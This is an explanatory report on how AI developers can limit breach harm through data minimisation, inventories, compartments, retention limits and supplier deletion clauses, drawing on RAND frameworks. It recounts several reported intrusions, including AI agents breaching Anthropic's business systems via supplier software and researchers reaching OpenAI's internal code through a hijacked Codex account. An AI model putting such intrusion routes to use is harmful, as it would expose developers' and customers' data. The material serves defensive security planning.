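# Keeping less sensitive data and planning its rapid destruction to limit harm from a breach at an AI developer

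## What an AI developer holds and how a breach does harm

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train large AI models and run them for customers. They accumulate material that outsiders want: test questions, passwords, design documents, chat archives, records of what customers typed, source code and the finished models. An intruder in the developer's systems can copy any of it. Security staff call this unauthorised copying exfiltration, and they call the time between the intruder's entry and removal the dwell time.

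Most security work aims to keep intruders out or detect them early. A developer can also assume that some will get in, and leave them less to find. Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the data that a stated purpose needs. A retention period sets the time after which the developer must delete a class of data unless an exception applies. One exception is a legal hold, an instruction to suspend deletion because material may be evidence. Deletion must include sanitisation, which means treating storage so that nobody can feasibly recover the data on it. For encrypted data, destroying every copy of the key can achieve this, a method called cryptographic erasure. Emergency destruction is the rapid, planned destruction of chosen material when its capture seems imminent.

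How much any of this is worth depends on what the developer holds and what a thief could do with it.

### What a thief gains

Evaluation data consists of the test questions, answers, grading rules and transcripts that a developer uses to measure what a model can do. Some tests cover dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and experts had to write hard questions and correct answers for them. The grading rules can be more dangerous than the questions because they may list which steps matter and which mistakes ruin the result. Transcripts may contain a model's full answers from runs with the safeguards off. Someone who steals this data gets dangerous knowledge that an expert has already sorted and checked.

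Other tests contain nothing harmful but are useful only while they stay secret. Once the questions circulate, they can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. The developer can no longer rely on the test to measure new models or to compare them with earlier models tested on it.

A credential is a key, token or password that grants access to a system. Thieves want credentials for that access, and the system may be far more sensitive than the place where the credential was stored. Credentials are sometimes stored carelessly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, repeats an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes saved to the hosting site GitHub contain an unprotected secret. A developer can revoke a stolen credential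 so that every copy stops working, but cannot do the same with a stolen document.

Internal documents and messages reveal a developer's methods. The valuable part is usually an algorithmic insight, meaning a technique or design knowledge that materially improves AI systems, such as a better way to clean training data or a recipe for adjusting a model after its main training. Such insights can reduce the amount of hardware a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the finding that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A rival who reads the right design document skips some of the research behind such improvements, and notes on failed experiments save the rival from repeating them. A thief without the computers, data and engineers to carry out a training recipe can make little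 direct use of it but can still sell it. Some insights lose their value within weeks because other people find them independently, while some stay valuable for years.

Customer logs contain what users typed and what the model answered, which can include medical worries, draft contracts and unreleased code. If these logs leak, most of the victims are outside the company. They had no say in how long it kept the logs, and the developer cannot make a disclosed conversation private again.

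Source code contains insights in a form that a competent engineer can run. It may also contain hard-coded credentials, and flaws that an attacker can study at leisure.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) contrasts the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, with the less than half a cent it costs to generate a thousand tokens (fragments of words) with it. Stolen weights are ready to use, while a stolen insight takes longer to become useful. However, whoever obtains the insight can apply it to one generation of models after another, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights strategically more valuable than any single model.

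All of this material also leads to derived copies, meaning data made from it that still reveals it, such as backups, search indexes, summaries, and models trained on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to AI coding assistants with access to a whole codebase, whose suggestions can reveal one team's method to an engineer who isn't authorized to open the file.

### A rough model of the harm

These stores do not all deserve the same effort, and a simple formula helps to rank them:

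Expected harm = Σ (p × c × v)

The sum runs over every data store. For each one, p is the chance that an intruder reaches it, c is the share that the intruder copies before the developer cuts off access, and v is the harm that disclosing the whole store would cause.

In an invented example, an archive of old test transcripts has p = 0.1, c = 0.5 and v = 200, in arbitrary units of harm, so it adds 10 to the sum. If the developer deletes the archive before any breach, it adds nothing, even if a firewall or a guard later fails. Separation, which here means moving the archive to a system that ordinary accounts cannot open, keeps the data but lowers p. If p falls to 0.02, the archive adds only 2. Fast response lowers c instead. With p still at 0.1, the archive also adds only 2 if a team throws the intruder out when a tenth of it has left, rather than half.

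Revocation does nothing for stolen transcripts, but it is the main way to limit the harm from a stolen file of credentials. Such a file is so small that c is practically 1 however good the response team is, and with p = 0.1 and v = 200 the file adds 20. If the developer can disable every key in it within minutes, v might fall to 10 and the file's contribution to 1. The formula counts only the harm from a breach. It leaves out the harm that deleting the archive could do if a court or an investigator will want it as evidence, or if safety researchers need the data.

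A fast response is more useful when the stolen data is large. Copying 2 terabytes at 100 megabytes per second takes about five and a half hours, so an alarm could allow staff to stop the transfer, while copying a ten-page document takes a fraction of a second. RAND relied on this difference when it chose to focus on model weights. Terabytes of weights are comparatively easy to monitor, whereas a description of the architecture can be sent over the network or memorized by an engineer.

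The formula has a serious weakness: it treats harm as proportional to volume, when one page can matter more than a terabyte. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture on which modern language models are built. Participants in their workshop thought an idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call. Intruders also search for what they want instead of copying at random, so the first one per cent of data taken may cause most of the harm. It therefore makes sense to define a "store" by its contents and not by its server, so that the few pages with the highest v are a separate term in the sum.

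Documents can also reveal more together than apart. Suppose two files each do 10 units of harm alone but 100 if the same thief has both, perhaps because one lists the settings of a training run and the other explains what they mean. The formula gives each file a v of 10, so with p = 0.1 and c = 1 the total is 2. The true total is 2.8 if an intruder must break into a separate system for each file, with independent chances of success, and 10 if one account opens both. Separating files therefore reduces expected harm by more than its effect on any single p suggests.

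With duplicates the error is in the opposite direction, because the same secret does its harm only once. For example, an intruder might have a 2 per cent chance of reaching a design document on a well-guarded server and a 20 per cent chance of reaching a forgotten copy in a chat channel. If the two risks are independent, the chance of the intruder reaching at least one copy is 21.6 per cent. Deleting the guarded copy lowers it to 20 per cent, while deleting the forgotten one lowers it to 2 per cent. A developer that starts with its tidiest systems because they are the easiest to clean can therefore delete a lot of data but barely reduce its risk.

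Good values for v are hard to find. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to quantify the impact of any particular theft and leave each organisation to decide which of its insights are sensitive. The products are therefore useful for ranking stores and showing which measures would act on each, but not for forecasting loss.

### RAND's frameworks for weights and for insights

The 2024 report remains the foundation, since the 2026 one adds to its measures without replacing them. RAND wanted developers and policymakers to share an understanding of how security measures translate into actual security. Drawing on the literature and on interviews with more than thirty experts, it listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights. It also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and described a security level to match each, though it judged the fifth level unattainable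 at the time. From the second level upwards, RAND advised that weights should be kept on servers and never on laptops, and that all copies should be kept on a small number of monitored systems with controlled access, because many other protections depend on this. A single less secure copy elsewhere leaves the weights open to theft even if the rest of the security is comprehensive.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights. They kept the five classes of attacker and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include former employees, people who draw secrets out of researchers in friendly conversation, and strangers who read a screen over someone's shoulder. These three would be of little use for stealing a file of several terabytes.

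Centralising works much less well for insights than for weights. Few people who use a model need to read its weights, so the file can stay behind a narrow interface. A training recipe, by contrast, may exist in code, internal documentation, a chat thread and the memories of a dozen people, many of whom need to consult it to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still recommend centralising insights as far as the work allows, but they build their levels around compartmentalisation. This means dividing insights into groups and controlling who and what may pass between the groups, so that no single break-in exposes every insight.

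They illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who works on training data and wants to know how another team's money-saving training recipe depends on that data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into the account of one person in that channel can then get the recipe. The table follows the same request through the five levels.

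| Level | Attacker it should stop | What an intruder in Dr Chen's account can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Every team's repositories, with the full recipe |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Her own team's files and a summary of how the recipe depends on data |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | A sanitised summary; unusual requests across compartments raise an alert |
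| 4 | About 100 specialists with state resources, a year, up to $10 million | At most the summary, marked so that a leak points to its recipient; the recipe is under separate keys |
| 5 | About 1,000 specialists with state resources, several years, up to $1 billion | At most the summary; no network connects the two teams |

The compartments lower p for the recipe. From the second level on, they do so partly by having the other team share only a summary, which takes very little effort and gives her all she needs. This is data minimisation applied inside the company. Later levels add deletion. The third calls for secure erasure of retired storage, and for build systems that assemble sensitive components only while a job runs. At the fourth, working copies expire automatically.

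The scenario is illustrative, and the levels rest on expert judgement. Of the twenty experts in the workshop, only one had expertise in AI research, compared with four each in security engineering and security leadership. This matters for the upper levels because they restrict how researchers work. The constraints become noticeable at the third level, and the fifth forbids all remote work on protected insights. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures are protective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection justifies the expense.

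They also ranked spies, recruiters and indiscreet conversation as the gravest threat to insights, and deleting files does nothing about what people remember. But some of the attacks they rated feasible even for an amateur with $1,000 exploit ordinary weaknesses such as exposed credentials and misconfigured systems. The harm an intruder can do after getting in that way depends heavily on how much sensitive data the developer has kept.

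## Finding every copy, including those held by suppliers

A developer can only delete or guard the copies it knows about, and a forgotten one, like the design document in the chat channel, may carry most of the risk. So before deciding what to delete, the developer needs an inventory of the kinds of data it holds, where each one is and who is responsible for it.

### Building the inventory

The developer should list classes of data rather than individual files. A large developer may have millions of files but only a hundred or so classes, such as "transcripts of biology tests" or "job applications". Each class needs one named owner, because members of a team tend to assume that a colleague is looking after the data. Each class also needs a purpose narrow enough to come to an end, such as "comparing the next two models with the current one" rather than "research". When the purpose ends, the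 owner can ask whether the company still needs the data. Some classes will have no owner because the person who collected them has left. Those deserve attention early, since nobody is likely to notice if an intruder opens them.

The owner then traces the data from the point where it enters the company. For every person or program that reads it, the owner asks what they save and who can read the result. People forget things, so it helps to check their answers against records. Administrators of the chat, storage and code systems can list the outside applications that have permission to read them. Invoices may also reveal, for example, a transcription service that one team bought without telling the security staff.

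Tracing mostly finds the copies that people remember making, so the developer also has to scan for others. A scanner can find exact copies by computing a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files, and comparing it with the hash of the sensitive original. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses excerpts and edited versions. To catch those, the author can put a unique random string on each page for the scanner to search for. The scanner can also search for a few distinctive phrases, in case someone has cut the string off. Many credentials have a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix, so a scanner can find them without being given the secret. But no text search will find a photograph of a whiteboard, a paraphrase or a file inside an encrypted archive.

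The scanner is itself a risk because it needs permission to read almost everything, and an intruder who took over its account could do the same. If it builds a search index, that index is a derived copy of all the text it has read. The finished inventory would also show an intruder what is worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving groups of protected insights codewords that reveal nothing about their contents, and treating the list that matches codewords to contents as sensitive. An inventory should have at least the same protection, and it should record where credentials are without recording the credentials themselves.

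The last step is to label each class of data by the harm its disclosure would do. The cost of producing the data and the seniority of whoever wrote it are poor guides. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce formal labels at the third of their five levels. Their example scale is "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", with written criteria covering both damage to the company's competitive position and security risk. The label then determines which compartment the data belongs in, who can approve access, and whether it needs special storage or extra logging.

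A label in a spreadsheet does little to stop someone from moving a file into the wrong folder. The recommendations at the same level therefore include a machine-readable tag on sensitive files. The operating system can read the tag and refuse to write the file to an unauthorised directory or sync it to a cloud service that the company does not manage. The tag is attached to the file, so a retyped paragraph or a photograph of the screen will not carry it. Derived copies also need a rule that anything quoting highly restricted material is highly restricted until the owner decides otherwise. Developers should apply the top label sparingly, because staff will get used to working around it if half the company's documents carry it.

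### The usual hiding places

Chat is often the worst place for overlooked copies, because someone who joins a channel may be able to read a file that a colleague pasted in two years earlier. Meeting software is a newer source of copies. It turns conversations that people would once have half forgotten into searchable transcripts, and may send them to everyone on the invitation, including guests from other companies.

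Some copies are a side effect of how technical tools work. A computational notebook, which combines code with its results, normally saves both, so a researcher who prints five test questions to check that a file has loaded also saves a copy of those questions. Cloning a code repository to a laptop usually copies the project's history too, including deleted files. Experiment logs may record a training run's settings, samples of its data and any credentials the program had loaded.

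AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, also leave transcripts. An agent asked to fix a broken test may open the question file, print part of it and quote it in its explanation. The engineer who requested the fix may not realize that the transcript now contains hazardous questions. If the company later trains a model on its agents' transcripts, that model is another derived copy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want an explicit review before anyone trains a model on documents that contain insights, and they would keep such a model inside the same security boundary as the documents.

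Backups preserve all of these, usually for longer than the originals. The inventory should record which systems each backup covers and how far back it goes. Otherwise, the owner will believe the data is gone once the visible copy is deleted, even though a backup still holds it.

Business software can hold a lot of sensitive data, but it is easy to overlook because it belongs to the sales, personnel and IT departments, which do no AI research. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, in a case from October 2026, a startup called Cathedral tried to break into Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as part of Anthropic's programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. Cathedral's human researchers failed for a few days, but its AI agents then got in within 12 hours by exploiting flaws in business software from outside suppliers. The agents reached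 meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and information on salaries and job offers.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems and had obtained contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. Cathedral also seems not to have reached employees' conversations with Claude. Anthropic added that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

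Both companies have an interest in how the story sounds. Cathedral sells offensive and defensive cyber operations to the US military and government, so a famous victim is good advertising. Anthropic has customers to reassure, and it accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing the full extent of what it did. If Anthropic is right about the source code and weights, keeping them apart from business systems worked. That separation did not protect the transcripts and messages, which accumulate by default and which few people think of as valuable. Shutting off access the same day may not have protected them much either. A million chat messages of 200 characters each come to about 200 megabytes, which takes two seconds to copy at the speed assumed in the earlier example. An intruder working through ordinary software would need longer, but probably not a day.

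Business records can also contain credentials for other systems. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how thieves in 2025 stole access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to take large volumes of customer records from the sales software Salesforce. According to Drift's owner, Salesloft, the thieves were looking for credentials such as cloud access keys and passwords. Support tickets are therefore worth scanning for passwords that customers pasted into them, even if the tickets contain nothing else sensitive.

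### Counting the copies of one hazardous test

An invented example shows how quickly copies multiply. A developer commissions an outside academic to write 300 questions that measure whether a model can help with a biological weapon. The file also contains the correct answers and grading rules. The academic emails it to the head of evaluations, who sends it to a contractor to check the answers. An engineer then adds it to the test harness, the software that puts the questions to a model and grades the replies. The team runs the test ten times and presents the results in a meeting, using slides that include a few of the questions.

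| Stage | Where the copies are | Copies | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Laptop, its online backup, sent mail | 3 | 3 |
| Head of evaluations | Inbox, downloads folder, team drive | 3 | 3 |
| Contractor | Work platform, its backup, two reviewers' laptops | 4 | 4 |
| Test harness | Code repository, six engineers' laptops, packaged software | 8 | 8 |
| Result logs | Ten runs, each in log storage and in an experiment tracker | 20 | 2 |
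| Slides | Deck on the team drive, same deck in chat, meeting transcript | 3 | 2 |
| Developer's backups | Team drive file, repository, ten logs, deck | 13 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **54** | **23** |

These 54 copies accumulated without anyone doing anything unusual. Fifty contain the whole test, and the other four contain the sample questions. The logs may be more sensitive than the original file because they also contain the model's answers. Seven copies are with the author or the contractor, where the developer cannot scan for them. If asked where the copies are, the head of evaluations would probably mention only the team drive and the repository, and deleting those two copies would leave 52.

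The number of places matters more for a breach than the number of copies, since an intruder who gets into the log storage can take all ten logs at once. If each of the 23 places had an independent 1 per cent chance of a breach each year, the chance that at least one leaked all or part of the test would be 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21 per cent. The real chances are neither equal nor independent. A thief with one stolen employee account may get into the mail, the drive and the chat together. This link makes a leak less likely than the formula gives, but the thief gets more when one happens.

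In practice the developer would not know that the total was 54. It can make a rough estimate by comparing two separate searches, as ecologists do when they count fish by catching, marking and catching again. Suppose a scan finds 36 copies, tracing finds 24, and 18 copies are on both lists. Tracing found half of the copies that the scan found, so it probably found about half of all copies, which puts the total at about 48. The two searches found 42 different copies between them, so by this estimate about six are still missing. The true number is 12. The estimate is too low because some copies, such as those on the reviewers' laptops, are hard to find by either method, so it is best treated as a minimum. A small overlap between the two lists suggests that the inventory is far from complete.

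A better design would create fewer copies. Under the third-level practice, the system assembles sensitive material only while a job runs, and removes the assembled result or restricts access to it when the job ends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have algorithmic insights in mind, but the practice suits a hazardous test equally well.

In the redesigned version, the academic writes the questions in a protected workspace that the developer runs, and the contractor's reviewers check them there. The repository holds the harness code and a reference number for the test. When a job starts, the harness fetches the questions from a central store, and a separate grading program fetches the answers and rules. Both delete what they fetched when the job ends. The ordinary logs record question numbers and scores, while the full transcripts go to a restricted store for the few researchers who need them.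 The slides use a harmless question written for the purpose. Lasting copies now exist in three places: the central store, the transcript store and an encrypted backup. On the same crude assumption that each place has a 1 per cent chance of a leak, the overall chance falls from about 21 per cent to about 3 per cent.

The job still has the questions in memory while it runs, and an ordinary computer may automatically write parts of its memory to disk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore also recommend turning off hibernation, encrypting the disk space that the computer uses as overflow memory, and clearing sensitive data from memory after use where that is feasible. Under this design, engineers can no longer glance at the question that made a run fail, and no tests can run when the central store is down. An intruder who can start jobs may be able to make the harness fetch the whole test,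 so permission to run it needs the same care as permission to read it. Redesigning the harness also doesn't remove the ten old logs, which someone still has to find.

### Compartments and shared code

An inventory also shows which data and systems one account can open together. At the third level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues replace informal sharing rules with documented compartments. The developer records each compartment's purpose, the kinds of insight it may contain, and the systems and repositories that belong to it. An authorisation list names the people who may enter, and staff regularly compare it with the access the systems actually allow. Logs record every read, write or export between compartments so that analysts can look for unusual patterns. Much of this is inventory work, so a developer that has already traced its data flows has a good start.

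Source code is an awkward case because engineers often want all of it in one place. Many companies use a monorepo, a single repository for many projects. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) notes that this makes it easier to work across a codebase but does not isolate projects the way separate repositories do. Plumb adds that AI coding agents increase the risk because they can have broad and persistent access.

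In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, learned that outsiders could reach its internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) is the intruders' own account, published by Hacktron, a small security company. Hacktron's researchers found one flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum and another in how OpenAI handled logins, and combined them to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. One of those employees had access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and through it the researchers reached the company's internal monorepo, a shared code repository. They submitted a harmless pull request, which is a proposal to change the code, to prove they had access, and then stopped. The intrusion took less than 72 hours.

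OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report and paid the company $6,500. OpenAI pointed out that its reward programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that the payment was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side. Hacktron sells security services, and its article invites readers with similar software to contact it.

Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Hacktron claims to have proved its access without learning anything sensitive, and Plumb reports that the researchers stopped before reading source code. However, 张 writes in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese-language summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, that they read files in the monorepo through ChatGPT and stopped when they realised they might come across sensitive data. The same article cites OpenAI's review, which found limited reading of code changes and of metadata about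 the private repositories. These accounts may be compatible if the files were trivial, but they don't support the claim that nobody read anything.

The account's full access matters more for planning where to keep data than what the three researchers chose to look at. According to unnamed sources in 张's article, the monorepo held algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but no model weights. Hacktron adds that employees could also connect Codex and ChatGPT to Slack and email, so one stolen login might have opened several stores that an inventory would list separately. OpenAI did not accept the proposed change, which suggests that its checks on code changes were working, but reading code needs no reviewer's approval. A developer that wants to keep a monorepo can still move its few most valuable recipes into separate repositories and limit what each agent can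 read as strictly as what it can change.

### What suppliers hold

Copies held by suppliers are harder to find than those in any of these places because the developer cannot scan suppliers' systems. It usually finds out what a supplier kept when the supplier is breached, and even then it may have to wait for the facts.

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to produce training data, and its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In spring 2026 hackers broke into it through malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed being "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on the library, but few other details of the breach are public.

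According to court filings and the hackers, the thieves took about 4 terabytes of data from Mercor: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The hackers were auctioning the data, so they had every reason to exaggerate. If the breakdown is right, nearly three quarters of the stolen data consisted of recordings and identity documents, some of which Mercor may have needed only once, to check who somebody was. The stolen data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

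Mercor's clients worried instead about exposing their training methods. A company that produces training data has to know what its clients want, and Mercor worked for competing developers, so one break-in may have revealed how several of them select data, how they have it labelled and what their training strategies are. None of the clients has confirmed such a loss. The most revealing instructions might fill only a few pages of those 4 terabytes.

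Among Mercor's clients, Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely, according to The Next Web, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Google was reportedly assessing the damage, and Anthropic made no public comment on its exposure. On 1 April a plaintiff filed a class action against Mercor, alleging that it had failed to protect people's data adequately. Meta's pause may have limited what Mercor would receive in future, but it could not retrieve the data Mercor already held.

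OpenAI had a much milder incident with Mixpanel, a company that analyses how people use websites. OpenAI reported in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that an intruder had exported a dataset from Mixpanel. The data covered some users of the site where customers manage their access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI later clarified that it also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users, including some who had written to its help centre. The dataset may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, referring websites and account identifiers. It did not include chats, passwords, keys or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

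The two cases differ largely because the suppliers needed different data for their jobs. Mercor could hardly produce training data without instructions, whereas Mixpanel had no need for customers' conversations and never received them. Even so, OpenAI might have sent Mixpanel less data. It used the service to understand how people used its site, and counting visits rarely requires a name or an email address. A random identifier would usually be enough, and OpenAI could keep the list that links identifiers to people. Some of the remaining details might still have identified a few users, but OpenAI warned its customers about deceptive email, which is much harder to send without addresses.

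Mixpanel noticed the intruder on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset 16 days later, on 25 November. During such a wait, a developer with a record of what it has sent can at least work out the worst case. For each transfer, the record needs only the date, the recipient, the class of data, the purpose and the agreed deletion date. Filling it in takes a minute when the data is sent, but reconstructing it later from old emails can take weeks.

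### Sending less, lending access and requiring deletion

The surest way to limit what a supplier can leak is to send it less, because this works even if the supplier is careless, dishonest or already compromised. A contractor who checks the answers to a hazardous test may need only a tenth of the questions, and researchers can turn off a transcription service when they discuss a new training recipe. However, a supplier that knows too little does poor work. Splitting a job among several suppliers reduces what each one can lose, but it creates more places to defend and more contracts to supervise.

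When someone outside the developer has to see sensitive material, the developer can give them access without giving them a copy. This comes up most often with the independent organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. Hurel and colleagues studied such access for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, which develops such models. After workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they rated the risks of different kinds of access. Access to evaluation data and results was one of the less risky kinds overall but scored high for accidental exposure, which fits the example of the slides and the chat channel. They describe the ratings as indicative, so the ratings are informed opinion rather than measurement.

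For the most sensitive work, Hurel and colleagues list environments that do not allow users to export data, and secure enclaves, which process data in isolation and keep it hidden from the rest of the machine. The evaluator logs in, runs the tests and leaves with an agreed set of results. They also give an example of what can happen when the developer hands over the material instead. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but approval could not stop them from passing on the file, and the full model, weights included, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

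Lending access has drawbacks. An evaluator who works entirely inside the developer's systems depends on the developer for tools and records, which is uncomfortable when the purpose is to check the developer's claims. Hurel and colleagues warn that restricted access can make evaluators less able to find risks. If an evaluator runs a private set of hazardous questions on the developer's machines, the questions may end up in the developer's logs, and the evaluator would then need the developer to promise to delete them. People can also photograph a screen, even in an environment that blocks exports. To make sure access ends, Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for closing each project and a search for dormant accounts.

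Contracts can cover the data that a supplier still has to hold. Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses that require evaluators to destroy data, along with policies for storing and retaining transcripts. The deadline for destruction strongly affects how much a breach exposes. A supplier that receives 100 files a month and keeps each one for two years holds about 2,400 at any time. With a three-month limit it holds about 300, an eighth as many. A clause that requires deletion only when the contract ends does not reduce what a breach before then would expose, and some contracts run for years. The clause should also name derived copies, such as logs, backups and models trained on the data, and bind the supplier's subcontractors. Otherwise the supplier can delete only the file it received and believe in good faith that it has complied.

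But a contract can't prevent carelessness. Hurel and colleagues describe a Business Insider report that a company working for Anthropic had left open to anyone a folder containing guidance on which websites to use in adjusting Anthropic's model. The report gave no evidence that anyone had misused it. A confidentiality clause would have given Anthropic grounds to complain, but only deleting material sooner or sending the company less of it would have reduced what was in the folder.

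Many customers ask for a deletion certificate, a signed statement that the supplier has destroyed certain data. A useful certificate identifies the data, the systems the supplier searched, the method and date of deletion, the person responsible, and any data the supplier has kept, for instance because a backup has not yet expired or a law requires it. The developer should compare the certificate with its own record of transfers. If it sent fourteen deliveries and the certificate covers twelve, somebody has to look for the other two. Preparing the certificate also makes the supplier search its systems, which it might not otherwise have done. If the certificate is false, it may strengthen a later legal claim by the developer.

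The supplier's deletion certificate cannot prove that no copy remains. The supplier can vouch only for the copies it found, and it faces the same difficulties the developer had with its 54 copies. Data may remain on a reviewer's laptop, in an attachment in a sent-mail folder, or in a question pasted into a chat. An auditor can confirm that a particular disk is empty but cannot rule out a second disk. The supplier also cannot certify that copies stolen before the deletion date are gone, especially if it never noticed the theft.

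## Deciding what to keep and for how long

Once the developer has an inventory, it can decide what to do with each class of data. It can avoid collecting the data, remove the fields that identify people, keep only a summary, move the data to offline storage, or delete it on a set date. The owner of each class should consider these options in that order, because the earlier ones leave fewer copies to find later. The developer can also combine them, for example by removing the user's name from a transcript on its first day and deleting the text three months later.

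### The choices in order

Developers collect a lot of data because their programs save everything by default. A multiple-choice test may need only the letter that the model chose, yet the test harness may also save the question, the model's reasoning and every setting. Turning this off causes problems only when something goes wrong. If a fault appears in March, for example, nobody can look back at full records of January's tests. One compromise is to record everything only while someone is investigating a problem, using a setting that switches itself off after a week.

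Removing identifying fields works for data that people still need to read. The developer can replace a customer's name with a random identifier, as OpenAI might have done before sending data to Mixpanel. Some engineers hash the email address instead, which is weaker because a thief can hash a billion known addresses in seconds and look for matches. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret number, prevents this unless the thief also gets the secret. Even with a random identifier, a thief can gather everything one person typed, and fifty chats may reveal who that person is by mentioning an employer, a street and a child's school. Changing the identifier every month limits how much text is linked to each one, but it also makes misuse that lasts for months harder to spot.

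Sensitive data is harder to remove from chat text than from a name field. A filter can look for credentials and addresses before the system saves the text, but it will miss some. If 0.5 per cent of a million chats contain a working credential and the filter catches 90 per cent of them, the system will still save 500 chats with a working credential.

A summary can omit the typed text. For an evaluation, it might contain the question number, the score, the date, and the versions of the model and the grading rules. Numbers are safer than prose because a model that summarises a chat may copy a password into the summary. The developer can also keep a random 1 per cent of the full transcripts. If one transcript in a thousand shows some fault, an archive of 7.8 million would contain 7,800 such transcripts, and the sample about 78. That is enough to estimate how common the fault is to within about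 a quarter, but the sample will probably not include a particular transcript that an investigator needs.

Offline storage is a disk or tape with no connection to a network. It suits data that people rarely need but can't recreate, such as the expert answers to an old test. An intruder using a stolen account can't reach it, so moving data there lowers p in the earlier formula but doesn't change v. An employee who can fetch the disk can still steal it, and an intruder may reach the data whenever someone plugs the disk in. People also forget what they have stored offline, so offline copies need deletion dates like any others.

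Scheduled deletion works best when the system sets the date as it creates the data, because people rarely get round to deleting data themselves. The retention period should start at creation or at a definite event, such as the retirement of a test. If it restarts whenever a file is opened, a backup program that opens the file every night may keep it for ever. Backups also extend how long data can be recovered. If transcripts are kept for 90 days and each backup for another 30, someone can recover transcripts that are 120 days old.

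### What leaked with and without names

A breach in autumn 2026 tested the practice of removing identifying fields. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two break-ins at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for other businesses. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and found that criminals had taken account and billing information and customers' credentials. On 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider and accessed datasets and other AI-related data.

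Some of that data came from Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. Notion used Fireworks to sort queries into categories for Insights, a feature that shows business customers how their staff use AI. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the attackers got chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, most of the records had no authors' names, workspace identifiers or responses from system tools. But they contained everything users had typed, including any passwords and keys.

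The Fireworks breach was roughly the reverse of OpenAI's Mixpanel incident, in which names leaked without chats. The lack of names in the Fireworks data made it much harder to look up what a particular person had asked, and so to embarrass or blackmail them. It didn't protect keys that people had typed into their chats, because a key works no matter who typed it. Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group, and UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats* reports that the company thought the group might have wanted to resell access to language models.

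The Drift thieves downloaded records in bulk and then searched them for credentials, according to AJC's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025). Anonymous transcripts are almost as useful as named ones to thieves looking for credentials.

Missing identifiers also make it hard to warn a transcript's author that a thief has the key in it, because nobody can tell which workspace the transcript came from. Notion told affected customers to change every login they might have typed into the chats during the incident. That is sensible advice, but it relies on people remembering what they typed.

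Keeping only a summary would have protected Notion's customers better. Insights needed to know how many queries fell into each category, so Fireworks might have been able to delete each query as soon as it returned the category. Neither Greig nor UA.News gives the age of the stolen transcripts, so we can't tell how many a 30-day limit would have protected. Notion deleted its data from Fireworks' systems on 3 November, ten days after the intruders reached the development machines. Fireworks at first believed that the incident affected only synthetic test data, and it didn't warn of real customer records until 6 November. Real transcripts may therefore have been stored where its staff expected only synthetic ones.

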